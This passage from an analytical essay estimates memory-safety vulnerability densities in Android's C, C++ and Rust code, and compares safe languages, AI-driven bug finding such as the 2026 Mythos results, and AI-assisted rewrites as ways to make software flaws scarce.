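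The figure is hard to reconcile with the annual counts if it is an average for all of Android's C and C++. Google said in 2021 that Android had tens of millions of lines of such code. At 1,000 vulnerabilities per MLOC, 20 million lines would contain 20,000, which would take 90 years to find at the 2019 rate. For comparison, *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) analysed 660 vulnerabilities of all kinds. The highest known density that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD was 33 per MLOC.

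The figure could instead refer to flaws per million lines of code added. If those 20 million lines were doubling every six years, as in Google's simulation, developers would add about 2.3 million a year. If they also introduced 223 vulnerabilities a year, that would be about 100 per million lines added, a tenth of Google's figure. Counting moderate flaws and flaws caught before release would raise this number. A fair comparison should include those caught before release, since the Rust estimate does.

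If C and C++ have 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code, Rust's density would be about 500 times lower before any correction for time, with a range of roughly 90 to 20,000 times. The ratio is very uncertain, but Rust's advantage is large even on unfavourable assumptions.

### Unsafe Rust

Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling C code, require operations that Rust's compiler can't verify. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. The CrabbyAVIF flaw was in unsafe code.

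If unsafe Rust were as flawed as C and C++, those lines would contain 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities at Google's density, or 20 at the lower one. People should have found about half of them by now, but they have found only one. This supports Vander Stoep's claim that unsafe Rust in Android is much safer than C or C++. He suggested that most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, and that reviewers examine those blocks more closely.

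Rust code elsewhere may not get such careful review. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites 187 memory-safety issues in RustSec, a public database of flaws in Rust software, and reports that about half of Rust libraries use unsafe code or depend on it. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) reports that programmers regularly misuse unsafe code. Android's low vulnerability density may therefore be partly due to careful review as well as to Rust itself.

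In December 2025, soon after Google's estimate, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), announced the first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel. It affected a new version of Binder, the driver that carries messages between parts of Android. According to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*, two parts of the driver could change the same list at once, which crashed the system but did not let an attacker take it over. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs the same day, but the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

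Two later flaws in the same driver involved memory handling. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes one that lets an attacker with access to the device write to memory that should be read-only. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64467* describes another that can release resources too early on 32-bit systems. If all three Binder flaws had been in Google's five million lines, the estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per MLOC, still within the original range.

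## AI bug-finding and safe languages as two routes to scarcity (2026)

Google left the old flaws in Android's C and C++ code to ordinary maintenance. In its 2024 post, it argued that bug-finding treats the symptoms of insecure code, whereas safe languages remove the cause. Teams needed constant pressure to run fuzzers and fix the bugs they found, and people still discovered vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

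In 2026, AI models began finding flaws that decades of human review and fuzzing had missed. Defenders could now try to make vulnerabilities scarce by finding and fixing existing flaws much faster, as well as by adding fewer new ones.

### AI-found flaws in old code

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix important software first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video.

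The OpenBSD flaw had been in the code since the late 1990s, so it was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for the two decades that Shi and colleagues covered. Neither study could include it because nobody had found it yet.

The flaw's age also fits badly with fast exponential decay. With Google's mean lifetime of 2.5 years, only one flaw in about 49,000 would survive for 27 years. With the 7.1 years measured for OpenSSL, one in 45 would survive that long. More likely, some flaws are much harder to find than others.

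Tests on other models support this. The security company Aisle gave eight smaller models the relevant code and detailed hints for two flaws that Mythos had found. All eight recognised the first, a simple buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified the other, in OpenBSD. Another company, Semgrep, gave several models the right files without the hints, and none found either flaw.

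Even so, finding a few very old flaws doesn't show that old code has as many flaws per line as new code. Suppose a program has ten million lines of old code with 200 flaws and one million lines of new code with 100. The old code has a fifth as many flaws per line but two thirds of the total. A search that finds half the flaws in each will turn up 100 old ones and 50 new ones, and the oldest will get the most attention.

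Counting the lines searched and the flaws confirmed in each code-age group would settle the matter. If AI tools found 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line in five-year-old code than in new code, Google's pattern would also hold for flaws that people had missed. If the densities were about equal, the earlier decline would mostly reflect what people were able to find. AI search is well suited to this test because a team can run the same model with the same instructions on every file.

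The largest published total for a single program has no such breakdown. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and Mythos found 271 of them. The decay model can account for this total without a huge hidden stock of flaws. The earlier rate was below 340 fixes a year. If flaws were being added as fast as they were fixed and lasted 4.1 years on average, Firefox could have had up to 1,400 flaws that existing methods would eventually have found. Finding about 30% of them in one month would produce April's total.

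Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, of low severity, although the project's maintainer had expected a long list. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more. Curl's developers have also rewritten the average line more than four times, and the program does far less than a browser. The result suggests that repeated searching can find nearly all the vulnerabilities that current methods can detect in a small program, though a better method might find more.

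The Linux kernel is much larger. In a discussion under LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a member of the kernel's security list wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day within about two years, and that most were now correct. Different people were also reporting the same bug, which had never happened before but now happened daily. The member suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, so the backlog might be shrinking.

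These duplicates suggest a limited supply of flaws by Geer's capture-recapture reasoning, but searchers who use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws even if the supply is large.

### Android's 2026 updates

The number of vulnerabilities fixed in Android's monthly updates rose sharply in late 2026. September's update fixed 180, October's 25 (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*), November's 216 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*) and December's 85. That is 506 in four months, or about 127 a month, compared with around 20 a month between 2019 and 2022.

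These totals can't be read as a count of memory-safety flaws or as a steady rate of discovery. The large updates come in March, June, September and December, according to 窓の杜's *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026). This quarterly batching distorts the totals, but it can't explain November's.

The mix of components also varies. Android updates usually have two patch levels, and the second adds fixes for the kernel and chip makers' components. October's update had only the first level, according to 窓の杜's *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026). This may explain part of the jump in November.

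The published categories also don't separate memory-safety flaws from others. CyberSec24's *Android December Update Fixes 85 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that 50 of December's flaws could give an attacker extra privileges. That category can include both memory-safety flaws, such as a use-after-free, and other flaws, such as a missing permission check.

Google doesn't appear to have published a count of Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2026. The latest figure is from Vander Stoep, who put them at less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. If the share were still 20%, the four updates would contain about 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities, nearly three times the number projected for all of 2024. If they were still being found at the 2024 rate, the updates would contain only about 12. The total number of vulnerabilities in the updates therefore can't alone show whether the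 decline has continued.

The increase in Android is part of a wider rise in vulnerability disclosures, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined across all kinds of software. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Half of the flaws that the group judged likely to have been found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others.

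The group thought this difference came largely from researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems, so it isn't good evidence that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. The doubling could be either the one-time clearance of a backlog or the start of a long run of discoveries in code that still has many flaws.

### Comparing the routes with the stock equation

In Google's stock equation, the stock of flaws grows by the inflow of new ones and shrinks by 1/τ of its size each year, where τ is the mean lifetime of a flaw. Safe languages reduce the inflow and AI search reduces τ, so the equation can be used to compare them directly. The table starts from the earlier example of 100 new flaws a year, a τ of 2.5 years and a stock of 250. It assumes that safe languages cut the inflow to 10 a year, that AI search cuts τ to half a year, and that both changes happen at once.

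| Change | New flaws per year | τ in years | Stock after one year | Stock after five years | Fixes over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Safe languages | 10 | 2.5 | 176 | 55 | 245 |
| AI search | 100 | 0.5 | 77 | 50 | 700 |
| Both | 10 | 0.5 | 38 | 5 | 295 |

After five years the two routes leave almost the same stock of flaws, but AI search reaches that level much sooner. From about five and a half years onward, safe languages leave fewer flaws, because their stock keeps falling towards 25 while the stock under AI search stays at 50. Combining the two routes brings the stock down to about 5.

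The routes differ more in the work they require. With AI search alone, developers fix 700 flaws in five years and then 100 a year indefinitely. With safe languages, they fix 245 in the same period, and the yearly number falls towards 10.

Both assumptions are optimistic. Even in Android, the amount of Rust added each year to Google's own systems code didn't match the amount of C++ until 2024. A τ of half a year is equally optimistic, because it includes the time needed to both find and fix a flaw.

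AI search has the advantage when code contains flaws that earlier methods could never find. If the code also contained 250 of these, using safe languages for new code would leave all of them in place, for a total of about 305 flaws after five years. An AI search that could find all 250 would leave a total of about 50, and one that could find only half would leave about 175.

### The repair backlog

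Finding a flaw faster doesn't shorten its lifetime if nobody has time to fix it. Organisations that run software commonly have tens of thousands of unresolved cases of known vulnerabilities and take several weeks on average to deal with one. The developers who write the fixes have limited time too.

A limit on repairs changes the comparison considerably. If developers in the example can fix at most 150 flaws a year and still add 100, the stock falls by only 50 a year. AI search then takes three and a half years to bring the stock down to 75, instead of about one. If they can fix only 100 a year, the stock doesn't fall at all. With the limit of 150, cutting the inflow to 10 a year frees most of the repair capacity for old flaws, and the stock reaches 75 in 15 months.

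Projects differ in their capacity to fix flaws. The kernel list member wrote that kernel fixes usually took a few days, although the security team had to bring in more maintainers to handle the reports. Projects with one or two volunteers can't do the same.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes software built to do this automatically.

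Attackers exploited about 18 different vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 the year before, according to Mascellino. Most of the growth came from flaws that already had patches. The number of previously unknown flaws exploited rose less, from eight a month to 11, although it reached 22 in August. Safe languages avoid the problem of patched flaws being exploited for the flaws they prevent, because those never need a patch.

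### Flaw types and attackers

AI search can find far more kinds of flaw than safe languages prevent. In February 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure. An AI agent had discovered the flaw, which let attackers run commands without logging in. It was a command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command, and Rust doesn't prevent that. In Android, flaws outside memory safety already made up about three quarters of known vulnerabilities in 2024.

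Safe languages have an advantage with some of the flaws that are hardest to spot by reading code. A use-after-free may depend on events in distant parts of a program, and a race condition may depend on two operations happening at nearly the same moment. Even when no one suspects a flaw, Rust's compiler rejects most use-after-frees, as well as data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination.

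The Rust compiler's guarantee of memory safety depends on the unsafe code underneath, so that code still needs to be searched for bugs after a switch to Rust. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used an AI system to find memory-safety flaws in the library that almost every Rust program relies on. Some of them could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust. Even so, Android's Rust code has a much lower density of memory-safety vulnerabilities than its C++ code.

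Attackers can also use AI to find vulnerabilities. Google reported in May 2026 that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. According to CyberScoop, VulnCheck found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026.

The advantage may depend on the software. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to perform best on widely used open-source programs, which resemble its training data, and worse on industrial control systems or medical devices. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness, while the system's manufacturer may not be looking for bugs at all. Safe languages don't help these systems either unless the manufacturer replaces the old code.

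### How much is left to find?

One analyst of Mythos's results estimated that the model, together with earlier AI models and methods such as fuzzing, had probably found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. The analyst reasoned that nobody had properly searched most of this code before, so Mythos found many easy flaws. Severe flaws also tend to be easy to recognise once someone reads the right part of the program. If the estimate is correct, no later model will find as many old flaws in the same code.

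Removing 75% of the flaws would reduce their density as much as about three and a half years of aging does in Google's decay model, assuming a τ of 2.5 years and no new flaws.

The opposing view is that each stronger model will find subtler flaws that the previous one missed. Linux's USB code supports this, since several new tools in succession found more flaws there. So does the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the smaller models failed to identify even with hints. The 70 to 80% figure is also an informed guess, as the analyst acknowledged, rather than a calculation from overlapping searches.

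A later model could be used to test this estimate. If searchers had found 300 severe flaws in some code and these were 70 to 80% of the total, between 75 and 129 would remain. The estimate would be wrong if a stronger model found 200 more that were already there during the first search. Developers would need to date each flaw to exclude any added since.

Schneier thought in 2014 that vulnerabilities were plentiful, but in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) he lists how plentiful and how easy to find they are among the unknowns that will decide whether attackers or defenders benefit. He expects AI to remove the obvious flaws first, which would make the remaining subtle ones more valuable to attackers.

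Schneier thinks the trend favours defenders of new software, because developers can search for flaws before release. He is less confident about old software, which often has no security team and sometimes can't be updated. deSouza (2026), a Google Cloud executive, also expects AI search during development to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers search existing code too.

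### Rewriting old code with AI

A third option is to replace old code instead of searching it for bugs, and AI makes this more practical too. Google advised against most rewriting in 2024, but its experiment with giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, shows how the effort required is changing.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes engineers using AI to rewrite the library in Rust. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that they gave Google's Gemini model about 3,000 lines of C and asked for Rust code that other programs could use in the same way. The engineers had to correct parts of the result, especially where Rust and C code exchanged data. They then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions to check that the images were identical, and fuzzed both versions for six days.

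The comparison revealed two faults in the original C code. One was a memory-safety vulnerability that an earlier patch had introduced, which fits Google's theory that such vulnerabilities are denser in recently changed code. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw, but Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version. The new library was about as fast as the old one, and Google could remove the sandboxes that had contained the old one.

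Given the one-seventh ratio from Google's model, rewriting five-year-old C++ would be as good value as writing new code in a safe language if it cost a seventh as much per line. Rewriting also removes memory-safety flaws without anyone having to find them, an advantage the model leaves out. It removes even flaws too subtle for any current search, provided the new code doesn't reproduce them in unsafe blocks.

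Google's Safe Coding team now focuses on replacing widely used C and C++ libraries with Rust versions, according to Jonkers in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor* (2026). Bradley and Sastry proposed a similar programme for important open-source libraries in *The Great Refactor* (2025).

Larger projects have also changed languages. Bun (2026), which makes popular tools for running JavaScript programs, described using an AI model for much of a rewrite from Zig, which lacks Rust's memory-safety guarantees, to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model.

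Android has thousands of times as much C and C++ code as giflib. A giflib rewrite also has a clear test of success, since it should produce the same image as the original. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, makes a related point in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* about two AI rewrites of curl, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. Curl has thorough documentation and thousands of test cases, and AI models had trained on its code for years. Stenberg argues that writing the code once was never the hard part, because curl is the product of many years of feedback and revision.
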